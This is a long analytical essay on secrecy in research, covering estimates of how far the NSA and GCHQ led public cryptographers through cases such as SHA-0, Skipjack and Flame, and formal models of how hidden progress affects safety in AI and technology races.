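Kantrowitz was writing about military technology in a long peacetime rivalry. He borrowed the philosopher Karl Popper's description of science as trial and the elimination of error, and argued that secrecy slows both. A new idea usually has to win support outside a hierarchy before anyone inside will listen, and in a secret project the inventor can hardly talk to outsiders. Some errors are easy to correct, but others are "cherished" because powerful people would lose money or prestige if anyone exposed them. In open science, opponents attack cherished errors in journals and meetings, whereas in a secret project the dispute becomes a political fight that the better-connected side tends to win. Secrecy hinders small improvements less than large ones, because small ones need little new knowledge.

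Kantrowitz expected the damage from secrecy to grow over time, because people who see colleagues use secrecy to hide mistakes and defeat rival agencies start to do the same. The habit takes time to spread, so a new organisation whose staff come from open institutions can work well in secret for a few years. He thought this explained the success of the scientific organisations the United States set up at the start of the Second World War.

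Kantrowitz also responded to a complaint from the NSA's Inman, who had warned that a handful of academic mathematicians might show other countries that their codes were weak. Kantrowitz pointed out that this assumed those countries' secret agencies would miss what a small open group could find, and asked why the same should not be true of the NSA. He proposed that governments fund cheap academic research alongside their secret programmes, by researchers with no access to the secrets. In cryptography, such research would give early warning of how an enemy might break American codes.

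The essay offers few cases, and Kantrowitz admitted that researchers like him are biased towards openness. The usual counterexample is the NSA, which had worked in secret for more than twenty years by the time it and IBM knew of differential cryptanalysis. Academics published the technique only in 1990. IBM may have found the attack by itself, which would weaken the example.

The disagreement is mainly about whether the drawbacks of secrecy grow over time. An agency can accept constant drawbacks for as long as its lead is worth them, but if they grow, the lead should shrink as the agency ages. The lead would also shrink if more outsiders took up the subject, so a shrinking lead alone does not prove Kantrowitz right.

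The NSA had some defences against the decay Kantrowitz described. Its internal magazine, *CRYPTOLOG* (1994), describes a summer programme that began in 1990 with eight young mathematicians, mostly undergraduates. They learned decades of classified mathematics in two weeks, and by the tenth week they had substantially solved two of the four problems the agency had chosen. Their quick progress suggests that the permanent staff had been missing something, as Kantrowitz would expect, but the agency got these fresh ideas without publishing anything.

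### Estimates of the NSA's lead

The NSA was already worried about its lead in 1989. *How far is the NSA ahead of the public crypto community?* (Blaze, 2008) describes a partly censored agency paper from that winter, written as a dialogue between a "liberal" who wants to share cryptologic technology with other countries and a "conservative" who does not. Both accept that public expertise is growing fast. The conservative relies less on the agency's better mathematics than on the gap between what outsiders know in theory and what they use.

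An NSA reviewer who attended the Eurocrypt conference in 1992 reported in the agency's internal magazine that there was "almost nothing at Eurocrypt to interest us", and called this good news. He thought academic researchers were doing excellent work, but in directions far from the agency's own, and he saw no novel attacks on old designs. Yet he passed quickly over a paper by Matsui and a colleague describing an attack on FEAL, the first version of the linear cryptanalysis that Matsui soon used against DES. Either the NSA already knew the technique, or its reviewer heard an important new attack and did not recognise it.

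Schneier's *The Legacy of DES* (October 2004) estimated that the NSA was two decades ahead of academics in the 1970s and perhaps "a couple of years" ahead in 2004, though he said that no one really knew. He based the first figure on how long academics took to understand the changes to DES, which was closer to sixteen years. For the second, he cited a flaw in an NSA hash function that academics had found four years after the agency, and a new analysis of that function's successor showing weaknesses he believed the NSA had not known about.

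Four years later, Blaze found the evidence mixed. He suspected that academics had become serious competitors in cryptography, and that the agency's large advantage was in subjects few civilians study, such as decoding unknown radio signals.

At a conference in 2010, Brian Snow, a retired technical director of the NSA's defensive branch, said the agency was still ahead by "a small handful of years, on average" (Waters 2010, *Cryptographers Warn About Security Dangers in the Cloud at RSA*). According to IT World Canada's *Former NSA tech chief*, Snow said the gap had been huge in the 1980s and the agency had been losing ground for twenty years. He described cryptography as a mature field that now moved slowly. If so, a lead of a few years would be worth less than it had been in the 1970s, because fewer discoveries would be made in that time.

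Adi Shamir, also on the panel, objected that he had searched hundreds of declassified titles from the NSA's technical journals and found nothing on public-key cryptography. Snow answered that people who invent the same thing independently do not always use the same words. Indeed, GCHQ and at least one NSA official had called the idea "non-secret encryption". Whitfield Diffie thought the law explained part of the lead, because some problems arise only when intercepting real communications, which academics are not legally allowed to do.

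Snow also gave a simpler reason for the lead: "We read what you publish, but we do not publish what we study." A former NSA employee told Schneier that he and many other cryptographers at the agency kept Schneier's textbook by their desks in the 1990s (Schneier, 2026, *The Intersection of Encryption and AI*). An agency that reads everything can never fall far behind on a published subject. Suppose it finds half of all techniques six years before anyone else and learns the other half from journals three months after their discovery. Its average lead is then almost three years, even though outsiders made half the discoveries first. A positive average lead therefore does not show that secret research is more productive than open research.

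### The flaw in SHA-0

The hash function that Schneier mentioned gives one of the few precise dates. A hash function reduces a message of any length to a short digest, which people can sign instead of the whole message. If somebody constructs two messages with the same digest (a collision), a signature on one is also valid for the other. In May 1993 the US government adopted the NSA's Secure Hash Algorithm, which produces 160-bit digests. The crude way to find a collision is to compute about 2^80 digests and look for two that match.

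On 22 April 1994, NIST announced that NSA researchers had found a minor flaw in SHA, but didn't say what it was. Schneier had posted the correction to a mailing list by June (*Thoughts on the NSA's correction to SHA*, 1994). It changed one line, so anyone could see where the flaw was but not how to exploit it.

The original algorithm, now called SHA-0, takes sixteen words of 32 bits each and stretches them to eighty. Each new word combines four earlier ones with the exclusive-or operation:

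W(t) = W(t−3) ⊕ W(t−8) ⊕ W(t−14) ⊕ W(t−16)

The correction rotates the result by one bit.

Chabaud and Joux showed in *Differential Collisions in SHA-0* (1998) why the rotation matters. Exclusive-or treats each bit position separately, so without the rotation, the third bit of every new word depends only on the third bits of the original sixteen words. The stretching rule then amounts to 32 identical, separate rules, each with sixteen input bits.

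An attacker flips one bit in some round, then flips five more over the next five rounds to cancel the effect. He may do this many times, but all his changes together must obey the stretching rule. Each small rule has only 65,536 possible inputs, so Chabaud and Joux could check them all, and 128 met their basic conditions. With a suitable pattern, they could find a collision in about 2^61 steps, half a million times fewer than with the crude method. The corrected version, SHA-1, adds a rotation that mixes the bit positions and prevents this shortcut, so their attack on it was no faster than the crude method.

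Xiaoyun Wang had independently found an attack in China in 1997. She and the French pair needed three to four years, even though they could see from the correction where to look. AI agents found the 2026 software flaws far faster from a vague hint, but finding a programming error is a much smaller task than inventing a new attack.

Chabaud and Joux worked at a French defence ministry centre, so the flaw became public partly because one government's researchers chose to publish what another government had withheld. Cryptographers elsewhere may have found the flaw earlier and kept quiet, so four years is an upper limit on the NSA's lead over its closest rival.

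Blaze counted SHA-0 as a blunder because the NSA had designed a flawed federal standard. But the agency found the flaw within a year and admitted it publicly, while Kantrowitz's theory suggests that a secretive agency would hide such an embarrassment.

### Skipjack and its one-round margin

Blaze's evidence on the other side included Skipjack, the secret cipher in the Clipper chip. Five outside experts, including the leader of IBM's DES team, examined it in 1993. *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report* (Brickell, Denning and colleagues, 1993) dates Skipjack's first design to 1987, its immediate ancestors to about 1980, and some of its building blocks to more than forty years before the review. Dozens of NSA evaluators had tried to break the cipher, many for at least a year, and the agency had included less experienced people who were not influenced by past approaches. The NSA had in effect created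 the opposition that Kantrowitz said secret projects lack. The reviewers had no time to repeat this work and mostly checked how the NSA had done it.

Reviewers found no practical weakness in Skipjack and said it would stay secure even if an enemy knew the design. The government kept the design secret partly because publishing it would have revealed techniques from ciphers that protected classified data. Publication would also have let people build compatible devices without the trapdoor.

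The government declassified Skipjack on 24 June 1998, and two groups of academics immediately began to attack it. *Cryptanalysis of Skipjack Reduced to 31 Rounds Using Impossible Differentials* (Biham, Biryukov and Shamir, 2005) describes a method that one group presented in 1999. Ordinary differential cryptanalysis looks for differences between messages that occur unusually often. This variant uses a difference that can never occur, so the attacker can rule out any guessed key that would imply it.

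The method breaks 31 of Skipjack's 32 rounds about four times faster than trying every key, but it fails against the full 32-round cipher. Biham and colleagues found that removing just three of the cipher's 320 exclusive-or operations would let a personal computer break it in seconds.

The NSA may have known of this attack in 1987 and used no more rounds than it needed, which would mean a lead of about twelve years. Alternatively, the designers may have been lucky. They arranged the rounds in four groups of eight, and may have settled on 32 for reasons unrelated to impossible differences. No public document shows which explanation is right, so Skipjack is evidence of skilled design but cannot be used to estimate a lead time.

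The system around the cipher was less impressive. Blaze, who had found a way around Clipper's trapdoor in 1994, listed the weaknesses in its protocol among the NSA's mistakes.

### Flame and Soliloquy

In May 2012 researchers discovered Flame, a program that had been spying on computers in the Middle East. It spread by posing as a Windows update with a forged Microsoft signature. Flame's builders forged the signature by exploiting collisions in MD5, an older hash function. In this kind of attack, the attacker chooses two different documents and adds calculated data to each until MD5 gives both the same digest. The attacker then gets a signature on the harmless document and transfers it to the other.

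Marc Stevens, a Dutch cryptanalyst, at first assumed that the Flame malware used the MD5 attack he had published in June 2009. His forensic software showed that it used a previously unknown variant, according to CWI, his research centre in Amsterdam. Fillinger and Stevens later reconstructed more of the variant in *Reverse-engineering of the cryptanalytic attack used in the Flame super-malware*. Somebody had clearly done advanced cryptanalysis in secret, but the date of the invention is unknown. Flame's builders may have been years ahead of Stevens, or they may have adapted the idea after reading his work.

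They did not need much of a lead, because Microsoft's systems still accepted MD5 even though outsiders already knew it was unsafe. The NSA's imaginary conservative had counted on this kind of gap between theory and use in 1989.

GCHQ's Soliloquy is a rarer case because the agency described its own failure. One of its mathematicians proposed the encryption scheme in 2007, hoping it would resist quantum computers. Between 2010 and 2013, GCHQ worked out how a quantum computer could break the scheme and abandoned it. The agency disclosed both the scheme and the attack in October 2014. Nigel Smart and Frederik Vercauteren had published a scheme with essentially the same kind of key in 2010, so academics caught up with the invention in about three years. Nobody can say how long they would have needed to find the whole attack, because GCHQ published it first.

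### Six lags and a rate

These cases can join the four from the 1970s. The table includes only techniques with a reasonably firm date for both discoveries.

| Technique | Secret discovery | Public discovery | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea of public-key cryptography | January 1970 | June 1976 | 6.4 |
| Encryption based on factoring | November 1973 | April 1977 | 3.4 |
| Key exchange | Autumn 1974 | November 1976 | 2 |
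| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974 or earlier | 1990 | 16 |
| Flaw in SHA-0 | By April 1994 | 1998 | 4 |
| Soliloquy encryption scheme | 2007 | 2010 | 3 |

The median lag is 3.7 years and the range is 2 to 16. The first three rows come from the same two groups working on one problem, so there are fewer than six independent cases.

To turn the lags into a rate, suppose that outsiders rediscover each secret at a constant rate λ per year. A secret that lasts t years and then falls contributes λe^(−λt) to the probability of the data. One that is still unbroken after t years contributes e^(−λt). If outsiders have rediscovered k secrets, and all the secrets together have lasted T years so far, the product is

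λ^k e^(−λT)

The likelihood is largest when λ = k/T, the number of rediscoveries divided by the total years of exposure. In the table, k = 6 and T = 34.8, so λ is 0.17 a year and the average life is 5.8 years. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the average life runs from 3 to 16 years, even if the model is right.

The larger problem is that T should include secrets that outsiders have still not found. For example, the agencies might also hold some techniques from forty years ago that nobody outside has rediscovered.

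| Unbroken secrets, each 40 years old | Total exposure, years | Rediscoveries per year | Average life, years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34.8 | 0.17 | 5.8 |
| 1 | 74.8 | 0.080 | 12.5 |
| 2 | 114.8 | 0.052 | 19 |
| 4 | 194.8 | 0.031 | 32 |
| 10 | 434.8 | 0.014 | 72 |

Including just one secret that outsiders have not yet found more than doubles the estimate, so 5.8 years is best read as the average for secrets that outsiders have already found.

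It is hard to guess how many other secret techniques there are. In *How Advanced Is the NSA's Cryptanalysis*, Schneier thought it reasonable to assume that the NSA had unpublished techniques against elliptic curves, which underlie much modern public-key cryptography. He inferred this from the agency's enthusiasm for elliptic-curve systems and named no specific technique.

Redacted documents are not much help either, because a deletion can cover something that outsiders learned long ago. Schneier (2025) reported in *The NSA's "Fifty Years of Mathematical Cryptanalysis (1937–1987)"* that in 2025 the NSA released a history of its mathematical codebreaking for the second time, still with many deletions. A reader noticed that the agency had removed all of page 13 but left its index entries, which include Alan Turing and Tunny, a German wartime cipher whose breaking is now well known.

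### Did the lags get shorter?

The four secrets from the 1970s lasted 7 years on average and the two later ones 3.5, but this is weak evidence that secret leads have become shorter. Two of the six lags picked at random would average 3.5 years or less a third of the time. The comparison is also biased, because a recent secret can appear in the table only if outsiders found it quickly.

Snow and the NSA's own 1989 paper both describe a shrinking lead, and they are the better evidence for one because both drew on knowledge of the secret work. However, Snow was speaking for himself, and neither gave examples that outsiders could check.

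Growth in public cryptography is enough to explain shorter leads, even if the agency itself did not decline. The call for a cipher that produced DES drew one serious response, while the 1997 call for its replacement drew fifteen submissions. Eurocrypt had 253 participants in 1992, whereas hardly anyone outside government had studied cryptography twenty years earlier. According to the formula for the life of a secret, fifty times as many equally good searchers should make a secret last one-fiftieth as long, but the leads in the table do not appear to have shrunk that much. This may be because only people looking for the same technique count as searchers, and the NSA's reviewer remarked that academics were working on other things.

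### Comparison with science and industry

A rate of 0.17 a year means outsiders had roughly a 16% chance of rediscovering one of these techniques in any given year. This is well above the 2–3% that Clancy estimated for a typical scientific paper and somewhat above the 10% he tried for important ideas. The average life of 5.8 years is close to the 6.9 years that RAND found for secret software exploits. Merton's long lists of multiple discoveries also suggest that a second discoverer is normal, though, like the table, they leave out ideas that nobody found twice.

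Industrial secrets get out much sooner, within about a year in Mansfield's data. Companies leak information in ways that are difficult or illegal for intelligence agency staff, so the cryptographic lags mainly measure how long outsiders took to reinvent a technique, while Mansfield's figure mainly measures how long a secret took to leak. A company that protects its techniques no better than Mansfield's firms did is unlikely to keep a lead for as long as the NSA did.

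An American law requiring publication after 18 months made most patent applications public about two years sooner. The economists Deepak Hegde, Kyle Herkenhoff and Chenqi Zhu studied its effects by comparing American patents with European patents on the same inventions, which the law did not affect. After the change, later inventors cited the American patents more often and sooner. Very similar patents also overlapped less, a further sign that secrecy had been causing duplicated work.

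The law revealed the most in fields where the patent office had been slow to grant patents, and the same study found that firms in those fields raised their research spending. A delay one standard deviation longer was associated with an increase of about 4%. In ordinary industry, then, firms invested more once they could see what others had invented. These firms were mostly building on one another's inventions, and many could profit at once, unlike rivals racing for a single prize.

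## Models of races in which progress is hidden

Firms that can all profit may invest more once they see one another's inventions. In a race for a single prize, a party that learns how far its rival has progressed may cut back on safety to overtake it, switch to a cruder method it can use immediately, or give up. Nobody can rerun a race to compare these responses, so economists and political scientists have studied them with formal models.

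### Why knowing a rival's strength can raise the danger

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

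A team can win by cutting safety if µ is small, but if µ is large, the teams usually differ so much in capability that cutting safety cannot change their order.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing its own choice alone. With two teams, the winner's safety is as follows, up to a maximum of 1:

- µ/(2e) if the teams know nobody's capability, including their own
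- x/(1 + e) if each team knows only its own capability, and the winner's is x
- D/e if both capabilities are public and the leader is ahead by D

The formula for public capabilities comes from the runner-up's choice between overtaking the leader and letting it win. To overtake a leader with safety s, the runner-up must lower its own safety to s − D, and its expected payoff is then also s − D. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is (1 − e)s. The two payoffs are equal when s = D/e, so if the leader chose more safety than that, the runner-up would do better by overtaking.

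Averaged over all possible capabilities, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity | µ | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Both capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 5% | 12% |

Public information is the most dangerous case in four of the six rows of the table. When capabilities are private, a team takes large risks only if it is weak, and a weak team wins only if every rival is weaker. The winner takes large risks under public information whenever the top two teams are close, which happens more often than all the teams being weak. But at low enmity and low µ, public information is safer than private information. The paper's abstract omits this exception, stating only that more information increases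 the danger.

Extra competitors widen the difference in risk between private and public information. With µ = 4 and enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk under private information from 4.7% to 4.0%, because a weak team is less likely to beat four others than one. Under public information the risk rises from 12% to 27%, because the top two of five teams tend to be closer together.

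In the safest case, teams do not even know their own capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when organisations knew their own resources but not how hard the problem was. It is less plausible once laboratories can measure their progress. The model also excludes luck, since the team with the higher score always wins, and it has each team choose its level of safety only once.

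### Openness and the leader's margin

Secrecy about methods differs from secrecy about progress because publishing a technique helps rivals catch up as well as showing them where they stand. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom considers what would happen if AI developers promptly released their code and algorithms. His argument uses no equations.

He expected openness to speed up the field only modestly. A single laboratory that chose to publish more would probably accelerate progress, since others could build on its work. But forcing every laboratory to publish might not speed up progress, because companies that could not profit from their ideas might invest less in finding them.

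He gave more weight to the leader's margin. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them will be near the front at the end. Suppose that making a finished system safe takes six more months. A leader twelve months ahead can do the work and still finish first, but a leader three months ahead cannot. A close race also discourages developers from using safety measures that reduce performance. If a safe system ran a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, only a developer far ahead could use it without losing the lead.

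Openness has safety benefits too. Outside researchers may notice dangers that a project's own staff tend to overlook, and developers who expect to share in a rival's success have less reason to rush. Bostrom thought openness about safety techniques was clearly good. He thought openness about capabilities had mixed effects, because it helps governments prepare but could intensify the race, as in his model with Armstrong and Shulman.

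He also thought that an algorithm published long before the decisive stage would probably have spread by then even without publication, so a laboratory might publish early and stop later. But if it can stop publishing whenever it likes, its openness is not a credible promise to share the benefits of advanced AI.

The case for keeping a margin depends on whether the leader would use it for safety. The leader might instead use the time to move further ahead, or might not know that it has a margin. For most of World War II, the leaders of the Manhattan Project did not know how far behind Germany was, and they kept going even after Germany had surrendered. Secrecy about methods creates a margin, but if rivals also hide their progress, the leader may be afraid to use that margin for safety.

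### Why public information is safer unless the race is decisive

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to the model of Armstrong and colleagues. Two states compete to build a dangerous military technology. The performance of state i is its capability minus its safety:

k_i = x_i − s_i

Its chance of beating state j is

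P(i wins) = exp(m k_i) / [exp(m k_i) + exp(m k_j)]

where exp is the exponential function and m is decisiveness. If a state leads by 0.1 in performance, it wins 55% of the time when m = 2, 73% when m = 10 and 99% when m = 50. Decisiveness is low when nobody knows which approach will work, and high when the technology is an improved version of something that already exists.

Suppose that two states know they have equal capability. If one of them cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about m/4 percentage points. That is half a point when m = 2 and two and a half points when m = 10. The price is one more percentage point of disaster risk in the half of cases that the state would have won anyway. The gain and the price balance at

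s = 2/(me)

up to a maximum of 1, with e again standing for enmity. At an enmity of 0.9, both states choose full safety when m = 2. They choose 0.37 when m = 6 and only 0.22 when m = 10, so the risk of disaster rises from zero to 63% and then 78%.

Closely matched states are thus very dangerous to each other when decisiveness is high, and they learn that they are closely matched when their capabilities are published. If the states are far apart in capability, publication reduces the danger. A weak state that cannot see its rival's capability may cut safety in the hope that the rival is weak too. Once it knows that it is far behind, it has little to gain from cutting safety, and the leader has little need to respond.

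Which effect is stronger depends on decisiveness, m. As m falls, closely matched rivals that can see each other soon become more careful, because a small cut in safety no longer wins the race. States that cannot see each other change their behaviour more gradually. In the example Emery-Xu and colleagues plotted (µ = 1.44, enmity 0.9), public information is safer than private information below about m = 6 and more dangerous above it. As in the earlier model, states that do not know their own capabilities are at least as safe as those with private information.

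The basic version assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's tests are dangerous too, both states choose less safety, because each state's caution partly benefits its rival. If neither state knows either side's capabilities, enmity is 0.9 and both contribute equally to overall safety, each chooses 45% less safety than in the basic version, unless it would have chosen the maximum there.

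Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with four historical cases:

| | Small gap between rivals | Large gap between rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities private | South African nuclear programme: low risk | Intercontinental missiles: high risk |
| Capabilities public | Space race: high risk | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: low risk |

The missile case fits the theory only partly. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted of turning out missiles "like sausages", hoping the United States would accept that it was behind. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union might have hundreds of missiles by 1959, and the United States raced to catch up. By 1961 the United States had learned that the Soviet Union had four missiles, while it had 40 itself. If false fear had been the main cause, production should then have slowed, but by 1965 the United States had more than a thousand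 missiles.

The space race better illustrates how a public demonstration can change a rival's priorities. The United States and the Soviet Union each knew that the other had a satellite programme, but President Eisenhower had not made the American one urgent. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, he raised its priority, and the first American satellite was in orbit four months later.

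Decisiveness is hard to measure, and it can change during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons. As the range narrowed, governments could predict much better what their money would buy. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat decisiveness, m, as fixed and known to both sides. They also fix each state's budget, so an alarmed state can move resources from safety to speed but cannot increase its total spending.

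### When a firm hides a breakthrough

The models so far have dealt with safety. *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races* (Kim and Poggi, 2025) examines how secrecy changes when someone finishes. In its model, two firms race to develop a product, and each can either use an old method or search for a faster one. A firm that finds the faster method can patent it and offer its rival a licence, or keep it secret.

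Suppose that a firm completes the product at a rate of 0.2 a year with the old method and 1 a year with the new one, and that a firm searching for the new method finds it at a rate of 0.4 a year. The old method then takes five years on average. Finding the new one and using it takes three and a half, so both firms begin by searching. Once one of them succeeds, the race can continue in three ways:

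| After the discovery | Calculation | Expected time left, years | Discoverer's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The discoverer shares the method | 1/(1 + 1) | 0.50 | 50% |
| The rival sees the discovery and rushes with the old method | 1/(1 + 0.2) | 0.83 | 83% |
| The discoverer hides it and the rival keeps searching | 1/1.4 + (0.4/1.4) × 0.5 | 0.86 | 86% |

In the last case, either the discoverer finishes the product or the rival finds the method too, at a combined rate of 1.4 a year. If the rival finds it, both firms have the new method, and the first to finish takes another half a year on average.

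A rival that sees the discovery does best to stop searching for the new method and rush with the old one. It then wins 17% of the time, compared with 14% if it keeps searching. By hiding its success, the discoverer lets the rival waste time looking for a method the discoverer already has.

The rival cannot work out from silence alone when to switch. As time passes, the other firm has had longer to find the new method, but a firm that had found it would probably have finished the product by now. At these rates the rival never becomes more than 40% sure that the other firm has the method, and it would have to be about 60% sure for rushing to be worthwhile.

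Nearly all the delay comes from secrecy about method. If the discoverer keeps the method secret but the rival can see that the discovery has been made, the race lasts four months longer than it would with sharing. Hiding the progress as well adds only another nine days.

A firm can also make money from sharing a method by selling a licence. Kim and Poggi assume the firm can charge the highest fee its rival would accept. Suppose research costs each firm $1 million a year, and a firm may keep using a method it invented itself even if its rival patents it. With a $10 million prize, the discoverer expects about $8.2 million from licensing and $7.7 million from hiding the method. With a $100 million prize, it expects $83.2 million from licensing and $84.9 million from hiding. At these rates, hiding becomes more profitable once the prize exceeds 29 times the yearly cost of research.

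A bigger prize can therefore slow the field. If the prize is too small, no firm enters the race. If it is moderate, firms search and share what they find, but if it is very large, they hide it. Sharing also depends on the law, because a patent is worth more if it can stop a rival from using a discovery the rival made itself. At the rates in the example, firms could be expected to license however large the prize, provided courts upheld the right to continue using one's own invention in no more than 75% of cases.

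*Preemption Games with Private Information* also warns that stronger patents need not lead to more disclosure. In its model, firms' hidden progress changes randomly. Duplicated work tends to occur early in the race, while the damage from rushing to be first comes later.

The result that moderate prizes encourage sharing depends on a market for licences. Governments building rival weapons have no such market, so a government that makes a discovery compares only the last two rows of the table and prefers to hide it, whatever the size of the prize.

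The model also leaves out the effect of an existence signal, because both firms already know how likely the search is to succeed. If news of the discovery raised the rival's search rate from 0.4 to 1 a year, the rival would do better to keep searching, and the race would last another 0.75 years on average, compared with 0.86 under secrecy. Hiding the discovery would then delay the product by about six weeks rather than nine days.

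### When news of a breakthrough discourages a rival

A firm may also announce a breakthrough hoping that its rival will give up. Kocourek (2021), in *Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race*, found that an announcement can benefit the firm only if research is costly and the rival has not already announced its own breakthrough. According to Ding, a 2026 paper by Kocourek and Kováč identifies when such an announcement makes a rival stop its research.

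A hypothetical example shows why the cost of research matters. Two firms each need two breakthroughs, which take a year each on average, and the prize is worth 2.8 times a firm's yearly research spending. A firm that thinks it is level with its rival expects a half chance of winning and 1.25 years of research to pay for. Its expected profit is 1.4 − 1.25 = 0.15 years of spending, so it continues. If it learns that its rival already has one breakthrough, its chance of winning falls to a quarter and its expected research time to 0.75 years. It then expects to lose 0.05 years of spending, so it gives up.

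If research were free, the firm would carry on with any chance of winning. It would also carry on if the prize were worth ten times the cost of a year's research, because a quarter of 10 is more than 0.75. News of a breakthrough therefore discourages a rival most easily when the prize is modest. Here too, a leader has more reason to keep a breakthrough secret when the prize is large, because announcing it no longer drives the rival out.

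When the rival gives up, the leader takes an average of a year to finish alone, compared with an average of nine months for one of them to finish if both had continued. The announcement makes the race less intense and widens the leader's margin, but it also delays the product.

An announcement discourages a rival only if the rival believes it. Khrushchev boasted about missiles he did not have to discourage the United States, and the Americans believed enough of it to be frightened but not enough to give up. A rival can also learn from an announcement that the goal is feasible, which encourages it to continue. Ding reports that another 2026 paper, by Shao and colleagues, combines this encouragement with the discouragement of learning that the leader is further ahead, and finds that firms disclose when the discouragement is stronger.

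### Why hidden progress undermines agreements to go slowly

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for AI companies to develop new capabilities more slowly so that safety research could catch up. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines whether two firms interested only in profit could slow down without a government forcing them.

At every moment, each firm chooses how fast to develop, from a pause to full speed. The level of capability that society can handle safely also rises, but more slowly than a firm's capability can. If the more advanced firm exceeds that level, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Each firm earns more as its own capability grows and less as its rival's grows.

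If the risk is low, the firms race, because neither will give up growth to avoid it. If the risk is high, a firm would slow down even against a rival that always raced. In between, racing and going slowly are both equilibria. The firms would prefer to go slowly, but each will do so only if it expects the other to.

A threat can hold the slow equilibrium together. Each firm keeps to the safe pace for as long as it has seen its rival do so, and races if it sees the rival break away. But firms develop models internally before they release them. If a rival can see progress only after a lag of L years, and safety advances at a fraction g of full speed, a cheating firm can build up an undetected lead of

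L(1 − g)

measured in years of full-speed work. With a one-year lag and g = 0.5, that is half a year's work. The rival can race once it finds out, but cannot take back the lead.

Fudenberg and Koh derive the longest lag at which cheating is not profitable. An invented example can show how sensitive this lag is. In it, a year of full-speed work raises a firm's own profits at a rate of 40% and lowers its rival's at a rate of 20%. Firms discount future profits by 30% a year, g = 0.5, and the disaster rate is constant whenever capability is ahead of safety.

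| Disaster rate per year | Longest lag at which both firms will go slowly |
|---|---|
| 0.10 or less | None |
| 0.11 | 6 months |
| 0.12 | 13 months |
| 0.15 | 3.1 years |
| 0.20 or more | Any lag |

Hidden progress matters most in the middle of this range. With a disaster rate of 0.12, firms could keep to a slow pace if they could hide their internal models for one year, but not if they could hide them for two. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten this period by letting an outside group that tests AI models, such as METR, follow their internal research. The group would have to reveal how capable the models were, but not how the firms had built them.

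Better monitoring makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it, because both firms racing remains an equilibrium at every lag. The model also makes restraint easier by assuming that there are only two firms, that they agree on the size of the risk, and that each sees the other's progress perfectly after the lag. A real agreement would have to cope with firms that think the risk is low, and might require someone to judge whether an ambiguous result broke the rules.

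### When a safety warning sets off pursuit

A laboratory may also reveal its progress while trying to make everyone safer, as in Ding's model of safety warnings. A warning gives the rival less reason to rush by proving that the danger is real, but more reason by hinting that the laboratory is well advanced.

The model has five main quantities:

- q is the chance that a laboratory with a dangerous finding is well advanced
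- u is how sure of this the rival must be for speeding up to be worthwhile
- K_H is what an advanced laboratory loses if the rival speeds up
- K_L is what a less advanced laboratory loses
- b is the benefit of a warning to the laboratory, including better defences and any reward

If q is no greater than u, a warning does not cause pursuit. If q is greater, the rival speeds up with probability

x = b/B, where B = K_H + (1 − q)u(K_H − K_L)/(q − u)

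up to a maximum of 1. With q = 0.6, u = 0.4, K_H = 2, K_L = 1 and b = 1.4,

B = 2 + (0.4 × 0.4 × 1)/0.2 = 2.8

x = 1.4/2.8 = 0.5

so half of all warnings set off pursuit.

Advanced laboratories make up 60% of those with dangerous findings, but they are more reluctant to publish warnings, so the rival does not always speed up when it sees one. If the rival speeds up half the time, a warning is worth 1.4 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.4 to an advanced laboratory and 1.4 − 1 × 0.5 = 0.9 to a less advanced one, after subtracting the expected loss from pursuit. Each publishes only if the effort of preparing the warning, measured in the same units, is less than that value. Suppose that this effort is spread evenly from 0 to 10. Of 1,000 laboratories with a dangerous finding, 24 of the 600 advanced ones publish, as do 36 of the other 400. Advanced laboratories therefore issue only 40% of the warnings, exactly the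 share at which the rival is indifferent between speeding up and not.

If a government pays laboratories to publish, raising b from 1.4 to 2.1, the number of warnings rises from 60 to 90, and advanced laboratories still send 40% of them. But the chance of pursuit after each warning rises from 50% to 75%, so an observer who studied only the warnings would miss the effect on the race.

A confidential channel to the people who can fix the problem works better in this example. Suppose a confidential report is worth 1.2 to a laboratory, slightly less than a public warning because fewer defenders see it. Some advanced laboratories then report privately. The total number of reports rises from 60 to 124, and only 10% of public warnings set off pursuit.

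Ding also proves that, without outside rewards, voluntary warnings lower the overall risk of an accident even when they provoke a rival. A laboratory that would itself suffer from an accident has no reason to publish a warning that makes one more likely. But outside rewards can make it profitable to publish a warning that does more harm than good.

The proof covers a warning that does not directly report performance. Anthropic's announcement of Mythos also summarised the model's benchmark results, so its rivals had less to infer.

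### Where the models disagree

Kim and Poggi, like Bostrom, expect secrecy about methods to slow the field, though Bostrom expects only a modest effect. They disagree mainly about what to value. Kim and Poggi consider the delay a waste, because their model contains no accidents. Bostrom puts more weight on his finding that secrecy widens the leader's margin, which is valuable if the leader uses it for safety.

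Whether secrecy about progress calms a race or feeds it depends on several conditions:

| Condition | Secrecy about progress calms the race if | Secrecy about progress feeds the race if |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the rivals | They are closely matched | They are far apart, and the weaker one does not know it |
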